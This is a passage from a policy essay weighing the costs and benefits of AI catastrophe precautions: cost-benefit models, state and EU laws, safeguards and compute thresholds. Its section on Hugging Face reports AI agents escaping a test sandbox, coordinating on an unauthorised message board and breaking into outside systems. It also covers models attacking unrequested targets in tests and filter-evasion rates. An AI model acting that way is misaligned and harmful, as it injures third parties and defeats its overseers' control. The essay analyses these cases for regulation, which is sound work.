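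On the unfavourable assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points, so the argument depends on whether it would achieve that much. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 points with a thought experiment rather than a measurement. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like this one, differing in whatever we are uncertain about, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The claim that it would is plausible but hard to check.

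The result also depends on the dollar value placed on a life. Medical analysts usually value years of healthy life instead, and American ones often cite a threshold of $50,000 a year, which Shulman and Thornley consider badly out of date. At $100,000 a year, they value the 0.1-point reduction at about $412 billion, only just above the cost of the package. At $50,000, the reduction would be worth half as much and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, although they believe many of its parts would still pass.

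For AI policy, the bigger limitation is that they test a package, with most of the money going to pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On their unfavourable assumptions, $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by about one in 65,000, which is a low bar. But the package can pass because its vaccines work, even if the AI spending achieves nothing. To find out whether the AI spending is justified, someone would have to apply the incremental test to each part.

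The economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) considers AI alone. It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that value would justify spending about 5% of output a year if the spending removed the whole risk.

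Each extra dollar of safety spending probably removes less risk than the one before, and Jones built a model on that assumption. In its baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade, money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, the average was 8.1%. In a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it, the best choice was to spend nothing.

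The baseline fails the ordinary break-even test, however. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person, and it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model counts ten years of income as one unit but enters the value of a life as if the unit were one year of income, which overstates that value about tenfold relative to the spending. With consistent units, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best choice would be to spend nothing.

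That doesn't rule out spending, because the inputs are guesses. If the risk is 2%, spending can remove at most 80% of it, and a year's output would remove 80% of that removable part, then the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety. Jones's simple calculation with $100,000 a person still holds as an upper limit on spending for a measure that removes the whole 1% risk. For a measure that removes 0.33 points, the limit is about 4% of output a year for ten years, or more than a trillion dollars annually. But the model doesn't support spending 8% or 16% of output.

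Jones's average of 8.1% also depends on the ranges chosen for the random inputs. The model draws the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that can be removed evenly from 0% to 100%, but nobody has evidence that every value in those ranges is equally likely. When Jones allowed the risk to be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Sunstein would recognise the problem, because the principle of insufficient reason similarly depends on how someone divides up the outcomes.

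In this paper, he takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The paper therefore can't show whether a pause is worthwhile. That question is closer to an earlier model in which he weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction.

### Could a tiny probability justify anything?

At the official value of life, some precautions still cost more than they are worth, so critics aren't quite right that this kind of reasoning justifies any precaution, however unlikely to help, if the loss is big enough. Reducing everyone's risk of death by one in a billion is worth about $3.9 million to the United States, which would pay for a small research programme but not for a national licensing agency. A $1 trillion pause would have to reduce that risk by at least one chance in 3,900 to be worth its cost.

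The objection is much stronger against people who count future generations in full. Jones notes that writers such as Ord and William MacAskill emphasise the people, potentially trillions of them, who might never live. If a government valued one trillion future lives at $11.8 million each, it would have to spend $1 trillion on any measure that reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in 12 million. Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots". A government that followed it might pay scientists to stop their research, build sealed colonies underground, and cut pensions and medical care to fund both. Voters would remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think it would be wrong to impose the policy on them anyway.

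Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments count what present citizens would pay to protect themselves, which limits the size of the loss. Some citizens also care whether humanity survives, for their descendants' sake or because extinction would end everything that earlier generations built. If citizens are willing to pay for refuges that would help civilisation recover, Shulman and Thornley think the government should fund those refuges. They expect a policy based on present citizens' interests to reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as one based on the interests of all future people.

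Very small probabilities remain a problem even when the loss is capped. With the cap set at the death of all Americans, a $100 million measure passes a cost-benefit test if it cuts the risk by one in 39 million, and nobody can distinguish a reduction that small from none. An opponent could equally claim that the measure raises the risk by one in 39 million, for instance by distracting a company's safety staff with paperwork. If regulators hold both claims to the same standard of proof, the two cancel out. The decision then has to rest on better evidence than this calculation, such as a test showing that a safeguard blocks a step on the way to a disaster.

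The legal researcher Alasdair Phillips-Robins argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022) that American agencies should use cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, but shouldn't rely on the numbers alone when they multiply a very low probability by an enormous loss. Agencies should also explain in words why a measure would work, so that outside experts and Congress can criticise the reasoning. He also opposes ignoring a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold, as some agencies do. The Supreme Court has allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances.

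Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman against Sunstein and thinks deciding without probabilities is incoherent in practical policymaking. Decision theorists have argued that if someone's bets break the rules of probability, another person can arrange a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. A common reply is that sensible people can refuse to bet on strange events. Phillips-Robins answers that a regulator can't refuse, because doing nothing is also a decision, just as a pedestrian at a kerb must either cross or wait.

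Sunstein's reply to Friedman applies here too, but break-even analysis avoids some of the disagreement. Phillips-Robins would have the regulator state a probability and check whether it exceeds the threshold. Sunstein would have the regulator ask whether any limits on the probability lie above or below the threshold. Both approaches lead to the same decision if every credible estimate falls on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise, the regulator must make a judgement under either approach.

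### What American agencies must do now

The official US guidance on these calculations is Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023. The government rescinded the new version in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 text, as the economist Joseph Cordes explains in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

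The 2003 text sets no special test for catastrophic risks. Phillips-Robins proposed adding an explicit discussion of them in 2022, while that text was in force, and now that it is back in force, the gap he wanted to fill has returned. Agencies must assess such risks under the general rules, which include both tests described here. If an agency can't put a figure on an important benefit, it should do a break-even analysis, which the circular also calls a threshold analysis. Agencies should also normally compare their preferred rule with a stricter and a looser one and look at what each step adds.

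Other parts of the guidance fit catastrophes less well. In 2003 OMB began requiring a formal probability analysis of rules with an economic impact above $1 billion. For a rule that expensive against an AI catastrophe, the agency would have to offer a distribution of outcomes for an event that has never happened. If the uncertainty comes from a lack of data, the agency may consider putting off the decision, although the circular states that delay has costs.

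The choice of version also affects the size of the benefits. The 2003 text has a default discount rate of 7% a year, and agencies also calculate results at 3%. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the rescinded version used 2%. The difference is modest for a danger a few years away but large for a distant one. Preventing $1 million of harm 30 years from now is worth about $130,000 today at 7% and $550,000 at 2%.

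The 2003 text also tells agencies to focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States and to report effects abroad separately. The rescinded version recommended a global point of view. For a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere, most of the deaths now fall outside the main calculation. This hardly matters when an agency compares a cheap measure with doing nothing, because the American deaths alone are enough to justify the measure, but it matters much more for an expensive extra step. In the invented example, a disaster that killed 8.5 million Americans and 200 million people elsewhere would count as a $100 trillion loss in the main calculation, and the pause would fail. If the agency valued every life equally, the loss would be about $2.5 quadrillion, and the pause would pass as long as it created no side risk.

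Direct government spending falls under Circular A-94 rather than A-4, which covers regulation. Robinson points out in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the government had not yet rescinded its 2023 revision of A-94, which resembles the abandoned version of A-4. A federal grant for AI safety research and a rule forcing companies to do the same research could therefore face different tests.

Circular A-4 applies only to agency rules. Congress can pass an AI law without the analysis the circular requires, and the voluntary accord that companies signed in September 2026 didn't require it either.

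## Are targeted safeguards enough?

Targeted safeguards usually cost the least of the disputed measures, so they pass a break-even test far more easily than a pause does. It is harder to judge how much of the danger they remove, because a catastrophe could happen in several ways and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. A terrorist could use a model for help with a weapon, a thief could copy a model and strip out its protections, or an AI system could act against its developer's instructions.

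### What each safeguard blocks

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities, for instance by asking a model the questions a weapons maker would need answered or having it try to break into a practice computer network. Developers pay for these tests, though government institutes also run their own. The results help developers decide which other safeguards a model needs, but testing doesn't block anything by itself, so its value depends on whether the results are right and whether anyone acts on them.

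Medicines regulators have long relied on compulsory testing, and Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain why it works for drugs. Researchers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and these harms appear in trials often enough for researchers to estimate the odds. The regulator also knows when a company is running a trial. Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly, because nobody has a full list of the possible harms and several companies may alter a model after its first developer has tested it. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests could remove some of these obstacles. They also point out that a regulator who can refuse approval gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. A duty to test without that power lacks this incentive.

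Tests can also mislead about what a capability means in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with the help of mid-2025 AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI help and 7% of those without it finished the series, even though models of that time did very well on written biology questions. Newer models may help more.

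Securing a model's weights protects them from theft. The weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its protections. The developer pays for the security, and its researchers lose some time if they can no longer reach the weights easily. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and concludes that keeping out the most capable states would take much more investment over the coming years. Developers can improve security against ordinary criminals sooner. None of this security helps with models whose developers publish the weights.

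Misuse filters check what a user asks and what the model answers, and block requests for help with, for example, a biological weapon. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025 as *Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of attempts to get round a model's refusals succeeded without filters, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters increased computing costs by about 24% and slightly increased the number of harmless requests refused. This evidence is unusually good because the test measured both the benefit and the drawbacks, although it comes from the company that built the filters.

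The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found a way past the protections of every system they tested. However, the time they needed to do so for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Filters like these will stop most amateurs and delay experts. A developer can go further by giving its riskiest capabilities only to customers it has checked, which excludes many attackers but also some honest researchers.

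Published safety plans and incident reports work more indirectly. If a company has to publish how it manages catastrophic risks, outsiders can criticise the plan and a prosecutor can compare it with what the company did. Incident reports may reveal a weakness that other developers share. Both mainly take staff time. There is little evidence that they prevent disasters, partly because the laws that require them are new.

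An outside audit checks whether a company follows its own plan. An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff. Amodei promised to admit such evaluators as the first step in his call for a slowdown, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw its recommendation on AI ethics, asks how companies would select these evaluators. An evaluator the company chooses and pays may hesitate to report bad news. Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, and the usual remedy there is rules on independence rather than an end to audits.

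Some defences lie outside the model. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against known dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. The companies and their customers pay for this screening, which works whether the buyer used a frontier model, a stolen one or no AI at all. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed some of the orders. After the software makers updated their products, the screening caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening protects only against biological attacks, and attackers can easily avoid it by using a supplier that doesn't screen.

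### Resilience instead of restricted access

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most of the effort into defences outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email to an employee looks much the same whether a marketer or a fraudster asked for it. Only the circumstances reveal the difference, and the people who run email systems and company networks can see them, so Narayanan and Kapoor think those people are better placed to stop the fraud.

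They also oppose nonproliferation policies, which aim to keep powerful models in few hands. The knowledge needed to train a model spreads, and the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls, so they doubt that governments can enforce such policies for long. Trying would leave society dependent on a handful of companies, and a failure at one of them could do widespread damage. It would also keep capable models from the people who defend computer networks. They recommend resilience instead, meaning steps that limit the damage from whatever goes wrong and help society adapt. Their examples include stronger cybersecurity, technical expertise in government, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

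This position is partly compatible with current AI laws, which already require incident reports and whistleblower protection. The disagreement is over filters, restricted access and limits on publishing weights. Resilience also makes sense when the odds are unknown, since better protection against epidemics is worth having whether or not AI makes them more likely. Most of Shulman and Thornley's package consists of such defences.

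The argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair a weakness first. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a software company can send out a repair overnight, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes months, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. A filter that deters most amateurs is then worth the modest burden it imposes, even if it fails against experts, and a few years of restricted access may provide time to build the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better case against restrictions meant to last indefinitely.

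### The duties in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its text. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. For an incident to count, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evaded control.

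Large developers must publish and follow a plan that describes how they assess these risks, secure unreleased weights, use outside assessors and manage the risks of using models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published plan, under the penalty clause reproduced in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

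But the plan can be weak. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, describes the bill as "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards. Late amendments had removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and made several kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm.

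New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Penalties for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has opened a portal where large developers must register by the start of the year, and in November its Attorney General announced a unit to enforce AI laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' plans. New York will therefore have people whose job is to judge the quality of those plans, although the law doesn't require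 their approval before release.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a plan and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A fact sheet from the technology supplier Carahsoft lists the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as in New York.

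Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate AI auditors in California but don't require developers to hire one. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not check their own earlier work or use staff who were responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the previous year. SB 813 lets the state approve organisations that meet a higher standard. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said nobody should expect the industry to "grade its own homework". For now, developers can still decline an audit, although having one may help them limit their legal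 liability.

Nine days later Newsom ordered his officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. His order also proposes approved verifiers inside frontier companies and a government-verified way to shut AI systems down. Experts will examine these proposals, and no company has to comply with them yet.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue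 of any company that counts as a large developer there.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for incident reports | Compulsory yearly audit | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, plans and audits a year later | 72 hours | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |
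| EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Without undue delay | No | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | None among its four layers | Outside auditor or evaluator, but voluntary | None |

The White House accord creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models don't break into other people's systems.

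On paper, the accord covers more than SB 53, which requires neither an audit nor a board committee. But it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both report success after very different checks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that abandoned its promises would damage its reputation, and perhaps its relations with the White House.

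No federal statute overrides the state laws, although the Trump administration has spent a year trying to limit them by executive action. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues, who expect that states may move faster than Congress.

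### What do the duties cost?

The official estimates for SB 53 cover only the state's spending. The Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year to handle reports, plus a one-time sum for equipment. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands a year to review the law's definitions, and enforcement would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands. The legislative analysis has no figure for developers' spending, which is the larger part of the cost if the plans are serious.

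Suppose, for illustration, that the state spends $5 million a year and six developers spend $10 million each, for a total of $65 million. Against a $1 trillion disaster, the law breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance by about one in 15,000. Even if the developers' costs were ten times higher, it would break even at about one in 1,700. Against a disaster that only just meets the law's definition, with $1 billion of damage, it would have to lower the yearly chance by 6.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe. The law is therefore worth the money if it even slightly lowers the chance of the largest catastrophes, but its value is doubtful if it works only against the smallest ones it covers.

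Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it would "formalize practices" that many frontier companies already follow. This suggests that the law adds little cost but also little safety, since the incremental test counts only what companies would not have done anyway. Anthropic answered that without the law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. The benefit then depends on how many companies would have done so and whether the penalty is large enough to deter them. If a serious safety programme costs $10 million and the penalty for not following it is $1 million, a company that cared only about money might choose the penalty, at least until the violations added up.

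One industry estimate is much larger. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA's chief economist estimates overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, of which legislators passed 131 in 2025, so it doesn't show what a duty to publish a safety plan costs a handful of frontier developers.

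The complaint about inconsistent rules has more substance. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the trade group's chief executive, told a panel in December that conflicting requirements burden smaller businesses most. The Business Software Alliance raised a similar objection to SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). For the frontier laws, the problem looks manageable. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' laws similar enough to form a national standard in effect. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline, and the strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

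Reporting may also create a security risk. In a letter opposing SB 53, CalChamber and two technology trade groups warned that hackers or foreign governments could steal the quarterly risk summaries from the state. The law limits access to officials who need the information and exempts the summaries from public records requests, and developers may redact sensitive details from what they publish. A stolen summary would still be useful to an attacker, but it contains much less than the model weights do, and the state can reduce the risk by asking for less detail.

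These duties fit the catastrophe exception better than any other measure in dispute. They impose small burdens compared with the losses they might prevent, and they preserve nearly all the benefits of AI. They are also easy to reverse. If filters prove useless, a developer can switch them off the same day, and a legislature can repeal a reporting duty without having lost years of research. Thierer favours similar measures but would make fewer of them compulsory.

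### What went wrong at Hugging Face

Most of these duties work only if the developer notices that something is wrong and can contain it. In July 2026 OpenAI failed to do either in time. The company was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) in an environment meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers.

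The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would score them. Nobody had instructed them to attack the company, and no terrorist or thief was involved, so filters on users' requests and protections against theft of the weights were irrelevant.

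The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company established only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. It then halted for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Two leading developers had therefore lost control of agents in their own tests, and one took months to disclose it.

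The tests had themselves become a source of danger. To check whether a model can hack, a developer gives it tools and encourages it to hack, so a mistake in isolating the model exposes outsiders. Critics of precaution warn about this kind of side risk. Testing is still worthwhile, because a developer that never tested would release the same abilities to the public without knowing it. But a duty to test needs to come with a duty to contain the test, and current laws leave containment largely to the developer's own plan.

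SB 53 might not have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from a full catastrophe, and nothing suggests that the attack caused any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, but excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to bring out. Lawyers could argue about whether secret messages between agents count as deception, and about whether a hacking test is designed to produce an escape. Near misses are the best evidence regulators are likely to get about a kind of disaster that has never happened, and the legislature removed many of them from the definition when it limited those three kinds to actual harm.

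The reporting deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident. If the incident was reportable, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, 15 days after it identified its agents, to tell California. Under a 72-hour rule it would have had until about 23 July. Neither rule could have made OpenAI notice sooner, and neither deadline would have started if it had never noticed.

The attack gives Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mixed support. The public learned of it from the victim four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source, which strengthens their case for investing in defences outside the AI companies. But they also expect ordinary engineering, such as limited permissions and monitoring, to keep AI systems under control. At OpenAI such measures either failed or were missing, even though the company had strong commercial reasons to avoid the embarrassment.

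The institute's later tests suggest that the problem extends beyond one badly built environment. In September 2026 The Next Web reported the results for an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with the company's filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. Every target was simulated, and the filters would probably have stopped many of these attacks in the public version. But testers often remove the filters to see what a model can do, so the tendency matters most in the developer's own laboratory.

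Duties that begin at release come too late for this danger. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a model, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. The California law also covers internal use through the published plan and confidential summaries, but it lets the developer decide how strong the containment should be. The accord's promise about hacking addresses this danger more directly, but it is unenforceable.

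Defenders of targeted safeguards can reply that the incident exposed a missing safeguard rather than a limit to what safeguards can do. A legislature could require developers to isolate dangerous tests, watch agents while they run, and report escapes even when nobody is hurt. These duties would still be targeted, and they would probably be far less burdensome than stopping development. An embedded evaluator with access to the agents' messages might also have spotted the unauthorised board before the attack, whereas one who saw only the company's summaries would have learned of it when OpenAI did.

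That reply is convincing while developers can still build an environment their models cannot escape and people can understand what the models do inside it. It weakens as models get better at finding software flaws, because the isolation is itself flawed software. A filter that stops 95% of misuse attempts leaves much less danger than no filter. Containment has to be more reliable than that, because a laboratory may run thousands of agents at once, and a barrier that holds for 99.9% of them would let one through on an ordinary day.

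## Is training compute a sound basis for deciding whom to regulate?

Most of these duties, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, apply only to developers who train models above a compute threshold. Lawmakers set these thresholds before anyone had shown that models of that size were dangerous. The threshold is therefore itself a precaution, and a badly placed one could burden harmless companies or miss dangerous ones.

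### What the threshold counts

During training, a model works through an enormous quantity of data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. An outsider can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their top speed. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, which gives

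$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 3 \times 10^{26}\ \text{operations}.$$

This run would pass the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations on its third day and the $10^{26}$ threshold in American state laws on its 29th. At 30% instead of the estimated 40%, the total would be $2.3 \times 10^{26}$, still above both thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips and excluding staff and experiments.

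These thresholds trigger duties but don't limit the size of the models developers may train. A compute ceiling would forbid runs above the limit, which makes it a kind of pause and a much heavier measure.

### Which developers the laws reach

The compute threshold in American regulation comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and to report their security measures and test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois all use $10^{26}$. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois figure matches the one in the order.

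The state laws have two tiers. Any company that trains a general-purpose model above the threshold has basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Heavier duties, such as the safety plan, apply only if the company's revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under the Californian text that AGORA reproduces, affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small AI subsidiary of a large company falls into the upper tier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models have no duties as frontier developers in New York.

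The EU's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may then argue that its model does not pose this risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users.

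| Law | Compute test | Other tests | Developers reached in late 2026 (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than $10^{25}$ | The Commission can add smaller models, and developers can contest the presumption | 15 to 20 |
| California, New York and Illinois, basic duties | More than $10^{26}$ | None | About 5 |
| California, New York and Illinois, heavier duties | More than $10^{26}$ | Revenue above $500 million | About 5 |
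| US executive order, revoked in January 2025 | More than $10^{26}$, or $10^{23}$ for biological models | None | None |

The estimates are rough because companies rarely disclose their training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models above $10^{25}$ operations by June 2025. If each developer had trained two or three of them, that meant 10 to 15 developers, and a few more have probably passed the threshold since. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number above the higher threshold at "only a handful of models" today. The revenue test makes little difference for now, because nearly every company training at that scale earns more than $500 million a year. New York's register of large developers should soon provide a better count.

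### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defend compute as a first filter. More training compute generally makes a model better at predicting its data, better prediction generally brings more capabilities, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it fails. These relationships are only approximate, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

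Supporters of compute thresholds prefer training compute to better proxies for risk because regulators can use it early. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is still time to improve security against theft. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model's design. A test of what the model can do offers neither advantage. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out universities and most startups.

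That last point matters most for cost-effectiveness. Suppose the duties cost each developer $10 million a year. If they apply to ten developers, they cost $100 million a year and break even if they lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. If they apply to 1,000 developers, they cost $10 billion. To justify the extra $9.9 billion, regulating the other 990 companies would have to lower the yearly chance by almost one percentage point. Few people believe that companies so far behind the frontier account for that much avoidable risk.

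Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on the condition that this crude filter triggers only modest duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. More expensive protections should depend on the test results, and a developer that took precautions early should be free to drop them if the tests find no danger. The EU's procedure for contesting the presumption fits this advice. California's law has no such procedure, but its duties are lighter.

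They also warn that the right level changes over time. In 2024, the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ caught the models at the frontier. Frontier training runs have grown since then, so the threshold is now below the frontier, although no one decided that it should be. A threshold below the frontier gives a larger margin of safety, but it also burdens companies whose models may turn out to be harmless.

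### Hooker's objections after two years

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected that no government had explained why it chose $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ rather than some other number. Cohere trains models and so has a stake in the question, but the objection is correct, and most of the states that have since copied $10^{26}$ have not explained the number either.

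Her main evidence was that small models were overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on how much data a model processes. Llama-3 trained on about four times as much text as Falcon, so it used roughly a fifth of the computation. The example still shows that methods and data matter a great deal. It doesn't show that a small training run can match the frontier, since both models were trained with less than $10^{25}$ operations.

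Hooker and her opponents accepted a 2023 estimate that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to 20. Hooker concluded that training compute misses much of the risk. Heim and Koessler concluded that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer, and doubted that such improvements would let a model jump ahead several generations.

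Both sides have since proved partly wrong. Hooker complained that the American threshold covered no existing model and might become "decorative", but several models now exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that 81 models will have passed $10^{26}$ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed $10^{25}$. If those forecasts are right, regulators will have too many models to examine.

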